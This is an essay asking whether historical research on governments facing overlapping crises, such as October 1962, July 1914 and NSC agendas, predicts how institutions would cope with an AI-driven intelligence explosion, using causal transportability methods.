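# Does evidence from past overlapping crises apply to an intelligence explosion?

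## What is the comparison between past crises and an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Some writers expect it to compress decades of technological and political change into a few years, so that governments would face many grave problems at once. Governments have faced milder sets of overlapping crises before, and historians and political scientists have studied how they performed. The comparison uses that record to predict how societies would cope with an intelligence explosion.

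The idea of an intelligence explosion is getting attention in 2026 mainly because AI companies have begun to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce builds still better systems. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Whether such a loop speeds up depends on r,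 the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, growth in research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and list frictions that could hold the loop back, including limited computing power and training runs that last months.

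### The terms, with examples from October 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island on October 22, and on October 28 Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, describes the crisis as the moment when the superpowers came closest to nuclear conflict. On October 20, Chinese forces also attacked India along a disputed Himalayan border. Brookings' *JFK's forgotten crisis* (2015) describes Kennedy following that war too, worried that it might draw in Pakistan. A *multi-crisis period* is a time like this, when the same decision-makers must handle several serious crises at once.

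The *driver* is the underlying cause of the crises, and in the cases that matter here it is a technology. Nuclear missiles drove the Cuban crisis, but the Himalayan war, which happened to fall in the same fortnight, grew out of a border dispute. In an intelligence explosion, a single driver would cause many of the crises.

*Responders* are the leaders, advisers, government offices and news media through which a society notices and handles a crisis. In the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, they included Kennedy's closest advisers, the staff who had the U-2 pictures ready for the White House a day after the flight, and John Scali, an ABC News correspondent who reported an informal Soviet offer to the White House. The White House and the Kremlin ran most of the crisis themselves, with relatively little input from the bureaucracies that normally work on foreign policy.

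*Response capacity* is the number of issues that responders can handle in a given time at an acceptable quality. *Overload* occurs when demands exceed this capacity, and responders handle issues late, neglect them or decide them badly. The National Security Council, the US president's forum for foreign and defence policy, is a mild example. Snyder (2025) catalogued the issues raised at its meetings from 1947 to 1993 and found that crises drew its attention away from other security matters.

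The *human step* is the part of a decision that a person must still perform and that AI cannot speed up. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter on October 26 that offered a way out, and the next day he sent another with a harder condition, the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second. Aides could translate both letters, check that they were genuine and draft replies, but the president had to choose how to respond.

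### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research organisation Forethought, ask the reader to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925.

The exercise moves an event in year *t* to 1925 + (*t* − 1925)/10, so durations also shrink tenfold. The Moon landing of July 1969 came about 44.5 years after the start of 1925, so it moves to about 4.45 years after, in mid-1929. On this timeline, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Nuclear close calls come more than once a year on average.

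The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted about 31 hours. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The week between the photographs reaching the White House and the announcement of the quarantine would have shrunk to about 17 hours. During that week, all the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured an air strike followed by an invasion, but Kennedy settled on the quarantine, a milder response.

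To support the view that less time would have led to worse decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. He later wrote that if they had had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The remark fits the exercise well, since 24 hours is close to 31. But it is one participant's judgement, made afterwards, about one crisis, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no other testimony for this view at this point.

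They also give a version in which the century keeps its normal length and people lose most of their day. Someone who sleeps 7 hours 20 minutes is awake for 1,000 minutes. A tenth of that is 100 minutes, so in this version everyone is awake for 1 hour 40 minutes a day while technology advances at its historical rate. MacAskill told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "a speedup in one way is the same as a slowdown in another". Counting waking hours bears that out:

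| | History as it happened | Events ten times faster | Awake 1 h 40 min a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours | 13 days |
| Waking time per person in the crisis | about 217 hours | about 22 hours | about 22 hours |
| Waking time per person over the whole period | about 609,000 hours | about 61,000 hours | about 61,000 hours |

The factor of ten is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century in a decade may well be an understatement. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about whether faster AI progress would speed up every kind of technology, because even AI systems that outperform people generally might have to wait for experiments, supply chains of specialised materials, and regulators. Their own tenfold figure is for AI progress alone, so it doesn't support a tenfold acceleration of history.

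### Unequal acceleration

If every process sped up by the same factor, events would turn out the same. Kennedy would think ten times faster, his aides would type ten times faster, and the crisis would end as it did. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point themselves, and they worry because acceleration would be uneven. Technology can speed up a great deal. People's thinking, learning and dealings with one another are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so these would in effect slow down relative to technology.

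Their example of a fixed schedule comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason for the delay may have been a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In a world changing ten times faster, 15 days would cover as much change as 150 days do now, and a four-year presidential term would cover as much as forty years do.

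AI would also speed up some sciences more than others. Mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, whereas a new drug still needs human trials. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill named such physical and regulatory bottlenecks as the biggest difference between the compressed century thought experiment and what is likely to happen. The thought experiment keeps every invention in its historical order, but AI would change that order, and a dangerous technology might come well before the defence against it.

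Taken literally, the 31-hour crisis does not fit this well. Much of what happened in October 1962 was done by people, such as Khrushchev composing letters, ships' crews turning back, and Robert Kennedy calling on the Soviet ambassador. Faster technology would not have made Khrushchev write ten times faster. The clearest case of technology setting the pace was the work on the missile sites, which American reconnaissance flights showed to be nearly operational within days of the quarantine. The version with the short waking day fits better because it slows both Washington and Moscow while the technology continues at its normal speed. It also suggests that the pressure would be worst in crises whose timing depends more on machines or biology than on an opponent who also has to sleep and consult.

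### The fixed-responder assumption

The thought experiment's conclusion that fast events lead to bad decisions also depends on the *fixed-responder assumption*, which is that response capacity and the way responders work stay as they were in the period the historical evidence comes from. MacAskill stated this assumption outright to 80,000 Hours: "Human decision making and human institutions don't speed up though."

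Whether faster events overload responders depends on how much the responders' capacity grows. If *D* is the number of issues that arrive in a month and *C* is the number responders can handle, they are overloaded when *D*/*C* is greater than 1. If events come ten times faster and capacity grows by a factor of *k*, the ratio becomes 10*D*/(*kC*). An office that was running at half its capacity would still be at half if *k* is 10, but would be at five times its capacity if *k* is 1, as the thought experiment assumes.

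The compressed timeline moves every date by the same rule, so it implicitly gives the Kennedy of late 1928 exactly the staff and equipment of the Kennedy of 1962. He has the U-2 and its film, and his messages to Moscow take hours. He does not have the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments set up because of the crisis. It began work in August 1963, ten months after the crisis ended, or one month after in the compressed timeline. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it cut the time for direct communication between the leaders from hours to minutes. If a message before the hotline took six hours to send, decode and translate, that would be about 2% of a 13-day crisis and nearly a fifth of a 31-hour one.

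The hotline also shows that responders can change quickly, and that they may choose to change only in part. It began as a teleprinter link, though it is popularly known as the red telephone. The two governments sped up transmission but chose text over voice, because leaders on a telephone would have relied too heavily on rapid translation, while text gave them time to read carefully before answering.

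In an intelligence explosion, the new tools need not arrive late, because the technology that produced the crises could also summarise intelligence reports, translate letters and draft options. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that superintelligent AI advisers "might help significantly". They add that the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions, and that institutions could no longer learn by trial and error over human lifetimes. They also doubt that help would arrive in time or that leaders would use it. Some challenges could come before AI is good enough to manage them. Rules on procurement and data privacy could keep the best systems out of government, and officials might distrust or dislike the advice. MacAskill expects companies to hand work to AI much sooner than governments do. When his interviewer suggested running Congress around the clock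 in shifts, he said it was possible but thought it unlikely to achieve anything close to enough.

With that qualification, the position is weaker than the thought experiment and easier to defend. It requires only that *k* be well below the speed-up in events, not that *k* be 1. How far below is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a president, a ministry and a newsroom. It also depends on what governments do beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse want civil servants to have access to advanced AI now, and Chan and colleagues recommend using AI in policy work so that institutions can respond faster. Both proposals assume that response capacity can increase.

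### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who invoke the compressed century may have any of three claims in mind:

- AI would create many challenges at once.
- People would be overloaded.
- Past overload shows how badly they would cope.

The claim about many challenges is a forecast about technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a long list of "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, the legal standing of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They note that many of these are not "about" AI, just as most of the troubles of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. Not every grand challenge is a crisis. For example, their list includes sharing out a sudden abundance, which could go wrong slowly and without an emergency.

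Overload depends on a government's capacity as well as the demands on it, so a long list of challenges isn't enough to show that a government would be overloaded. If its capacity had grown tenfold, it might handle ten times the business no worse than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capacity would lag behind demand. They argue that rapid progress would pose distinctive problems, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but not that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

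The question of whether evidence from past overlapping crises applies to an intelligence explosion concerns only the claim about past overload, which is an inference from history. This inference relies on *transfer*, which means applying a finding from one setting to another. The transfer can fail even if the other two claims are true. Badly overloaded leaders in an intelligence explosion might make mistakes that Kennedy's advisers never did, such as approving a stream of competent-looking AI recommendations that nobody has time to check. Past leaders neglected some problems because no one had prepared a paper on them, while a leader with AI staff might neglect problems for lack of time to read the papers.

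## What happened to decision-makers who faced several crises at once?

Researchers know a good deal about leaders facing one severe crisis but much less about leaders facing several at once. Hermann (1969) complained that studies of crises had produced little cumulative knowledge, because each described one episode and attention then moved to the next. Later researchers did compare crises, but the best-known comparisons still take each crisis separately. These comparisons can show how fear and short deadlines affect judgement. To learn what happens when crises compete for the same people's attention, researchers need a record of what those people dealt with and what they left alone. Snyder's catalogue of US National Security Council meetings comes closest to such a record.

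### Crises on the president's agenda

Snyder, a colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, counted 2,738 topics at the 1,010 formal meetings that presidents held between September 1947 and January 1993. He matched the meetings with the International Crisis Behavior dataset, compiled by other scholars. The dataset counts an episode as a crisis if it brings threat, urgency and uncertainty. It lists 292 crises for those years, 47 of which directly involved the United States. On an average meeting day, 2.3 crises were under way worldwide.

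Snyder then searched for keywords to find which meetings had dealt with a current crisis. For the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948–49, the keywords were Berlin, Germany, Soviet and USSR, so the search could also pick up Soviet topics unrelated to the blockade.

Presidents did not convene the Council more often during crises. It met about once every 16 days whether or not a crisis was under way. The agenda did change:

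| | Meetings | Crisis topics per meeting | Other topics per meeting | All topics per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis under way and on the agenda | 236 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Crisis under way but not on the agenda | 665 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| No crisis under way | 109 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Only 236 of the 901 meetings held during crises dealt with a current crisis (26%, though Snyder's text says a third). Presidents discussed 0.4 fewer other topics at those meetings than at the rest of the meetings held during crises. The difference was 0.6 topics in Snyder's regression, which controls for the president, the president's year in office, the number of current crises, war, approval ratings, economic conditions and other factors. A difference of 0.6 over 236 meetings comes to about 141 topics that presidents might otherwise have discussed.

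The effect is real but small. The 141 topics displaced over 45 years come to about three a year, or 6% of the non-crisis topics that presidents did discuss. Agendas also grew during crises, so roughly one other topic dropped out for every two crisis topics added. Meetings held when no crisis was under way anywhere had 2.2 non-crisis topics on average, the same as crisis meetings, so that comparison shows no loss. Snyder treats the other meetings held during crisis periods as the proper comparison. That seems right, because presidents apparently brought more business of every kind to the Council in those periods.

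These figures are weaker evidence about simultaneous crises than they first appear. The 236 meetings had 277 crisis topics in total, so at most 41 meetings can have had more than one. Snyder's main result therefore mostly concerns how a single crisis affects the rest of the agenda. His regression also includes the number of crises under way in the world. Each additional crisis was associated with 0.1 more crisis topics per meeting and almost no change in other topics (0.007 fewer, with a standard error of 0.042). But this estimate controls for whether a crisis was on the agenda, so it leaves out any displacement that additional crises caused by getting onto the agenda. Most of the 292 crises also concerned other countries, though Snyder got similar results when he counted only crises that involved the United States, NATO or the Soviet Union.

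Snyder doubts that his results would hold for other countries, and he notes that his data end with the Cold War. He also notes that his model treats each meeting as independent, although decisions made in one meeting may shorten or prolong a crisis and so affect the Council's later agendas. He leaves out informal meetings, such as President Johnson's Tuesday lunches. He counted topics rather than minutes because a short discussion may only mean that everyone agreed.

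Truman's attention was divided during the Berlin blockade, but he made a decision that was good by most standards. He held nine Council meetings between January and June 1948, and none dealt with the worsening situation with the Soviets, despite a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and a cable from the American commander in Germany warning that war might come suddenly. Over the 11 months of the blockade, 16 of the 25 Council meetings dealt with Berlin. Truman was also fighting an election that he looked likely to lose, while civil war continued in China and the first Arab–Israeli war broke out. General Omar Bradley, the army's chief of staff, later thought that the election had kept Truman from giving Berlin his full attention. Yet Truman chose to continue an airlift rather than try to break the blockade by force, avoided a war and won the election. Counts of meeting topics don't measure the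 quality of decisions, and most of the evidence that does concerns one crisis at a time.

### July 1914

A much-studied case is the crisis that led from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 to the First World War. Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, analysed the published diplomatic papers of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Great Britain and Russia to learn how stress affected the flow of messages between leaders, their sense of time, and their view of the options open to themselves, their allies and their enemies. He split the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal volumes of documents, so the early periods are long and the last ones short. To test whether time pressure grew, he ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as important to a decision, and checked whether the periods from July 29 to August 4 ranked above those from June 27 to July 28.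 The coders who classified the statements had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Holsti later summarised the results, and the political scientist Alexander George quotes his summary in a review of the field, *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986). As stress increased, the volume of communication grew vastly and time pressure mattered increasingly. Leaders often disregarded or rejected information that did not fit their expectations, and they concentrated on the immediate consequences of their actions. They saw few and shrinking options for themselves and their allies, but believed their opponents were fairly free to choose. The German Kaiser, for example, told the Tsar that it was still in the Tsar's power to avert disaster.

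Leaders in the 1914 crisis were partly right to think they had few options, because their bad war plans would have constrained even a perfectly calm leader. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Moltke, replied that "an army of a million cannot be improvised". Other steps were closer to accidents. On July 25 the Tsar approved a partial mobilisation and added the Baltic fleet in his own handwriting, and none of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany.

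Holsti wanted to test whether the channels of communication were overloaded, but he had no quantitative definition of overload and left the problem unresolved. A large number of telegrams may mean that foreign ministries were overloaded, or that they were working hard on the most important problem in Europe. He did address the possibility that leaders claimed to have no choice in order to put the burden on the other side. Papers meant only for use inside a government followed much the same pattern as the rest, which suggests that the leaders believed what they wrote.

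It is harder to say whether stress made the outcome worse. Holsti notes a contrary view from Theodore Abel, who concluded in 1941 that states decide to fight after careful calculation and long before hostilities begin. If Abel was right, the narrow reasoning of the final week came too late to cause the war. Either way, July 1914 is evidence about only one crisis. Five governments became involved one after another, but all were dealing with the same confrontation.

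### How complex the leaders' reasoning was

Psychologists can compare leaders' reasoning in different crises by scoring its *integrative complexity*, a measure explained in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003). It has two components. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint or aspect of a problem, and integration means seeing how these are connected, for instance through a trade-off. Trained scorers read passages from letters, speeches or minutes. Suppose an adviser in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had written that the missiles must go and that nothing else mattered. That passage would score 1. If he had accepted that there was a case for an air strike and a case for a blockade, it would score 3, and it would score higher if he had also worked out the trade-offs between them. The score depends on the structure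 of the reasoning, so an argument can score highly and still be wrong.

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war (1914 and Korea in 1950), and three ended peacefully (the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis). The leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 but rose in the Cuban missile crisis.

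The rise in 1962 is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that danger and haste make leaders think worse. Kennedy and Khrushchev had less time than the leaders of 1914, and a nuclear war was possible. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) scored American officials before, during and after the crisis and found moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments. Advisers with a reputation as hawks did not differ significantly in complexity from the doves. The officials' private remarks were significantly more complex than their public statements, so speeches probably understate how carefully a government is reasoning.

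That last result matters for other studies that rely on speeches. In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (1977), Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez scored speeches about the Middle East at the UN General Assembly and found that complexity dropped in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. A government preparing its public for war, or warning an enemy, might simplify its speeches on purpose.

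The link between simple reasoning and war could also run in either direction. Leaders who overlook alternatives may stumble into war, and leaders who have decided on war no longer need to discuss alternatives. An event such as an armed attack may also cause both the simple reasoning and the war. *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) used a newer set of texts from the leaders of three great powers. Leaders showed less complex reasoning in crises with violent triggers, but more complex reasoning when the crisis threatened their country's existence or grave damage. Leaders with less complex reasoning chose more extreme responses, but this association was not independent of the trigger and the threat. So the gravity of a crisis alone does not seem to make leaders' reasoning simpler.

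Much of this literature also depends on the same two episodes. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, again compared 1914 with 1962, using newspapers as well as diplomatic documents. In 1914, British and German accounts increasingly played up the other side's interest in power and played down their own side's, which added to the sense of threat. In 1962 the pattern was different. The study adds useful support from another measure, but it does not add a third crisis. The scorers also came from a small group. Suedfeld acknowledges in *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), his review of more than thirty years of this research, that he and his students did most of the early studies.

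Two explanations of the changes in complexity have different implications for a leader facing several crises. The *disruptive stress* explanation is that severe and prolonged stress wears down people's ability to reason in complex ways. For example, General Robert E. Lee's complexity score fell from 4.60 at Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as the Confederate army ran short of men and supplies, and recovered as soon as he decided to surrender. The *cognitive manager* explanation is that people ration effort, reasoning in more complex ways about important problems and in simpler ways when time is short or they have other problems to solve at the same time. Guttieri and colleagues found that the American pattern in the missile crisis was compatible with both explanations.

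If people ration effort, a president with two crises might think carefully about one and crudely about the other, and an average across both would hide this. This would resemble the displacement Snyder found on the Council's agenda, but within one person's reasoning. The 1977 and 1995 studies don't test this, because they take one crisis at a time. October 1962 might allow a test, since Kennedy was also following the war between China and India during the Cuban missile crisis. A researcher could score his private remarks about India and Cuba from the same week.

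### Stress, performance and George's three levels

George's review offers one explanation for why people sometimes perform well under pressure and sometimes badly. He defines psychological stress as the anxiety or fear that people feel when they perceive a severe threat to something they value. Research on many kinds of task suggests that performance follows an *inverted U* as stress increases. More stress makes people more alert and more willing to look for information up to a point, but beyond that it damages their judgement.

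The curve implies that a second crisis might make a leader who is below the turning point more vigilant and better at handling both crises, but might make a leader who is already near it handle both worse. It also implies that results from single crises can't simply be added up, because the harm from a second crisis depends on how much strain the first has already caused.

George warns against using the curve for prediction. The turning point differs between people, between tasks, and between individuals and groups. It also varies from one occasion to the next for the same person doing the same task. Most of the experiments used students, often working alone, on tasks less complicated than a president's. The curve is also hard to apply to history because researchers can't usually measure how much stress a past leader felt, as George says of a large series of case studies from the International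 Crisis Behavior project. Without that measure, a historian can explain any good decision by moderate stress and any bad one by acute stress.

Those case studies found that decisions often improved in a crisis, or at least stayed acceptable. As counterexamples, George cites some striking breakdowns. Stalin seems to have become depressed for a time after the German invasion of 1941. The British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse when the Suez invasion failed in 1956. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, was mentally and physically incapacitated after China defeated his country in 1962. Stalin's and Nehru's breakdowns followed military disasters, so they can't explain the decisions that led to those disasters.

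George separates three levels at which stress can help or harm: the individual leader, the small group of advisers and the larger organisation. Individual leaders may cope by putting a decision off, telling themselves that it isn't urgent yet. If they face a deadline, they may talk up the option they already prefer and talk down the others. Under acute stress, people tend to fall back on solutions that worked before and give less thought to side effects and long-term consequences.

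A small group of advisers can steady a leader, but its members may start protecting one another from doubt. The psychologist Irving Janis called this *groupthink*. Observers said President Johnson's inner circle similarly united against critics during the Vietnam War. A group can also make up for an individual's failure. In 1984 a former high official of the Kennedy administration told George that two important members of Kennedy's advisory group had been unable to cope during the missile crisis and had become passive. The others noticed and took over their duties. Whether a study found a breakdown would therefore depend on whether it measured those two people or only the group's decisions.

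In large organisations, stress often has good effects at first. Offices search more widely for information, and standard procedures and rivalries get in the way less than usual. But George reports that organisations subjected to frequent or perpetual crises may search less well. The more frequent the crises, and the less time there is to adapt contingency plans, the more likely officials are to apply a ready-made plan mechanically to a situation it does not fit. Fast-moving crises may also bring more information than an organisation can absorb. These points are the closest his review comes to overload from several crises, but he gives no figures for them. Crises in quick succession also differ somewhat from overlapping ones, since officials may finish with one before the next begins.

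### Governments already differed in how they coped

Leaders with equally good judgement may perform very differently if one gets better advice. In *Bureaucracies at War*, the political scientist Tyler Jost asks why some states are more likely than others to miscalculate when they start international crises. By his count, states have fallen short of their goals in over half the crises they have started since the Second World War. He attributes part of the difference between states to the rules that determine which officials can advise a leader and whether those officials can see one another's information.

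Jost finds that systems he calls *integrated* tend to help leaders avoid miscalculation. In these systems, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can all reach the leader and check each other's reports. In a *siloed* system, they can reach the leader but don't share information with each other, so mistakes go uncorrected. In a *fragmented* system, the leader keeps them at a distance, and they have little reason to search for information or speak candidly.

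Both crises that Kennedy followed in October 1962 involved governments where advice did not reliably reach the leader. During much of Khrushchev's time in office, neither the Soviet foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main bodies that advised him. In 1961 Nehru began placing military outposts in territory that China also claimed, partly because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India could not hold the outposts, but this information did not reach him effectively. More staff would not necessarily have helped, because people in the government already had the information.

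Leaders may also choose a poor system deliberately. A well-informed bureaucracy can oppose them in public or even help to remove them, so some leaders accept worse advice in exchange for political safety. Jost studies the decision to start a crisis and does not measure how governments cope with several at once. But his evidence shows that response capacity depends on political choices as well as on how many people are available and how skilled they are.

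When a president is busy, other officials may take over some of the work. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, studied this in American embassies. They used data on over 5,000 agreements that the United States made with individual countries between 1989 and 2016, and on the number and experience of officers at each embassy. They treated a re-election campaign as a sign that the White House was busy. Earlier researchers had found from minute-by-minute records of presidents' meetings and calls that presidents spent significantly less time on foreign policy in the six months before they stood for re-election.

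An embassy's resources mattered more during those periods. Having one standard deviation more officers was associated with a rise of about 18 percentage points in the rate of signing agreements, which was normally about 0.52 per country every six months. For the measures of experience, the rise was between 8 and 15 points. Other explanations are that presidents might want agreements to show to voters, or might want to lock in policies before a possible defeat. Malis and Thrall ran further tests to separate these explanations from their own, and still prefer the view that embassies had more freedom.

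Elections are useful for research because their dates are fixed, so events abroad can't have caused them, but they aren't international crises. For a case closer to a crisis, Malis and Thrall quote Paul Gardner, a former ambassador, who recalled that diplomats in Indonesia could pay more attention to local conditions in the early 1970s because the White House was absorbed with Vietnam. Diplomats could also lose this freedom quickly. In the late 1960s, an economic officer in Algeria negotiated a $28 million commodities agreement on his own initiative. Just before the signing, a dispute over an American's expropriated farm drew political attention to Algeria, and the agreement never took effect.

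Agreements are an imperfect sign of good performance. Diplomats tend to want closer cooperation with their host country than officials in Washington do, and a successful negotiation helps their careers. When a president is busy, embassies may therefore make more decisions, but not the ones he would have made. The Berlin blockade shows both the benefit and the danger of subordinates acting on their own. General Lucius Clay, the American commander, started the airlift without guidance from Washington. He also recommended sending an armed convoy through the blockade. Officials in Washington thought this would amount to starting a war, and Truman did not take Clay's advice.

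Some of Snyder's 141 missing topics may have gone to officials who handled them well, and others may have gone to nobody. The Council's agendas don't show which topics were neglected. Only the neglected ones would be signs of an overloaded government. The rest would mean that only the president was overloaded.

The studies also differ in how far the responders changed within them:

| Study | Several crises at once? | What stayed the same | What varied |
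|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder | Often in the world, seldom on one agenda | A council chaired by the president, with staff who prepare the topics | Presidents, control of Congress, world events |
| Holsti | No | The leaders, ministries and war plans of one summer | The five governments |
| Suedfeld and Tetlock | No, five crises taken separately | Leaders reasoning in diplomatic messages | Governments, weapons and communications from 1911 to 1962 |
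| Guttieri and colleagues | Not examined, though two overlapped | One president's officials | Private or public setting |
| George | Discussed for organisations, without figures | People doing the searching, judging and choosing | Personality, group and type of organisation |
| Jost | Not examined | A leader with the final say and officials who advise | Who has access and who shares information |
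| Malis and Thrall | No, a campaign competes with foreign policy | Diplomats working under a president | Staff numbers, experience and presidential attention |

In all of these settings, people read the reports, prepared the options and made the choice, but those people varied a great deal, even in a single office. Eisenhower discussed 1,227 topics at Council meetings in eight years, or about 153 a year. Nixon discussed 96 in five and a half years, or about 17 a year. This difference does not produce Snyder's result on crises, because his regression compares each president's meetings mainly with that president's other meetings. But the ninefold gap is far larger than the loss of 0.6 topics from a meeting that also dealt with a crisis. Part of the gap may only reflect how much business Nixon did outside formal meetings. Even so, the number of issues that reached the president in the Council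 depended much more on how he used it than on whether a crisis was on the agenda.

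## When does a finding about past crises apply to a future one?

If Nixon could run the National Security Council so differently from Eisenhower, a council staffed partly by AI might differ even more. The simplest response is to assume that a finding carries over until someone gives a compelling reason why it doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this *simple induction* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

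Simple induction sometimes works. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives the example of parachutes, which prevent serious injury so effectively that differences in the fragility of people's bones hardly matter. Findings about crises, such as the small effect on Council agendas, are rarely so robust. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out another problem with simple induction. People who know little about a new setting know of few ways in which it differs, so they have few reasons to doubt that a finding applies there. This problem arises for an intelligence explosion because everyone knows little about it.

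In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that most work on applying findings to new settings lists what might go wrong but seldom says what must be true for it to succeed. They write that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they offer a method for writing those assumptions down.

### The assumptions as a diagram

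Pearl and Bareinboim draw each cause as an arrow. A simple diagram for crises has four items and two routes:

- driver → number of crises → quality of decisions
- driver → response capacity → quality of decisions

A new technology can make decisions worse by producing more crises. It can also make them better or worse by changing the responders. The compressed century thought experiment leaves out this second effect by treating the responders' capacity as unaffected by the technology, which is the fixed-responder assumption.

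Pearl and Bareinboim then add small squares to show where two settings may differ. A square pointing to response capacity would mean that past and future governments may differ in their capacity, or in how the driver affects it. Leaving out a square for the quality of decisions means making a strong assumption that, with the same load and capacity, a future government would make bad decisions as often as a past one did. This assumption is easy to miss because nothing in the diagram marks it. If every item had a square, there would be no reason to think the two settings had anything in common, and no finding could transfer.

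Their main example is medical. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and doctors want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the doctors can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and average these effects using the ages of New Yorkers. The formula is:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z  P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)
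```

For crises, let *y* be a bad decision, *x* a driver that brings a heavy load of crises, and *z* the kind of staff a government has. P describes the past, and P with a star the future. The term do(*x*) means someone sets *x*, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. The formula multiplies the past error rate for each kind of staff by the share of that kind in the future, then adds up the results.

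This version is correct only if the driver does not affect capacity. If it does, the formula becomes:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z  P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)
```

Only the last term is different, and is now the mix of staffs that future governments have when the driver is present. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a trial uses a marker such as cholesterol as an early sign of whether a drug will prevent heart disease. Once the trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it. Later patients' cholesterol responds differently to the drug, even though they live in the same place as the trial's patients.

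The second formula also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the driver and capacity. For example, a rich country might have more advanced AI and better ministries than a poor one, but its ministries might have been good without AI. Comparing the two countries would then exaggerate AI's effect on capacity.

Both formulas use error rates from experiments, but nobody assigned past crises to governments at random, and badly run governments may get into more of them. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives the second formula with observed rates instead of experimental ones. The two versions agree if nothing unmeasured affects both the cause and the outcome, which is doubtful for wars and blockades. Both formulas also require the future mix of staffs. The doctors can look up the ages of New Yorkers, but the mix of staffs in an intelligence explosion has to be forecast.

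The way researchers measure capacity also matters. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the Los Angeles researchers don't know people's ages, so they record language skills, which tend to improve with age. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills will differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. Headcount is a similar stand-in for an office's capacity. Ten officials with AI assistants may handle far more than ten officials did in 1990, so an adjustment based on headcount would treat two very different offices as equal.

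### An example with invented numbers

Suppose historians found that, under a heavy load, past governments with weak staffs made bad decisions 40% of the time and those with strong staffs 15% of the time. These numbers are invented, and no study in the crisis literature supplies real ones.

| Future mix of staffs | Calculation | Share of bad decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% strong, 80% weak | 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 40% | 35% |
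| 80% strong, 20% weak | 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% | 20% |
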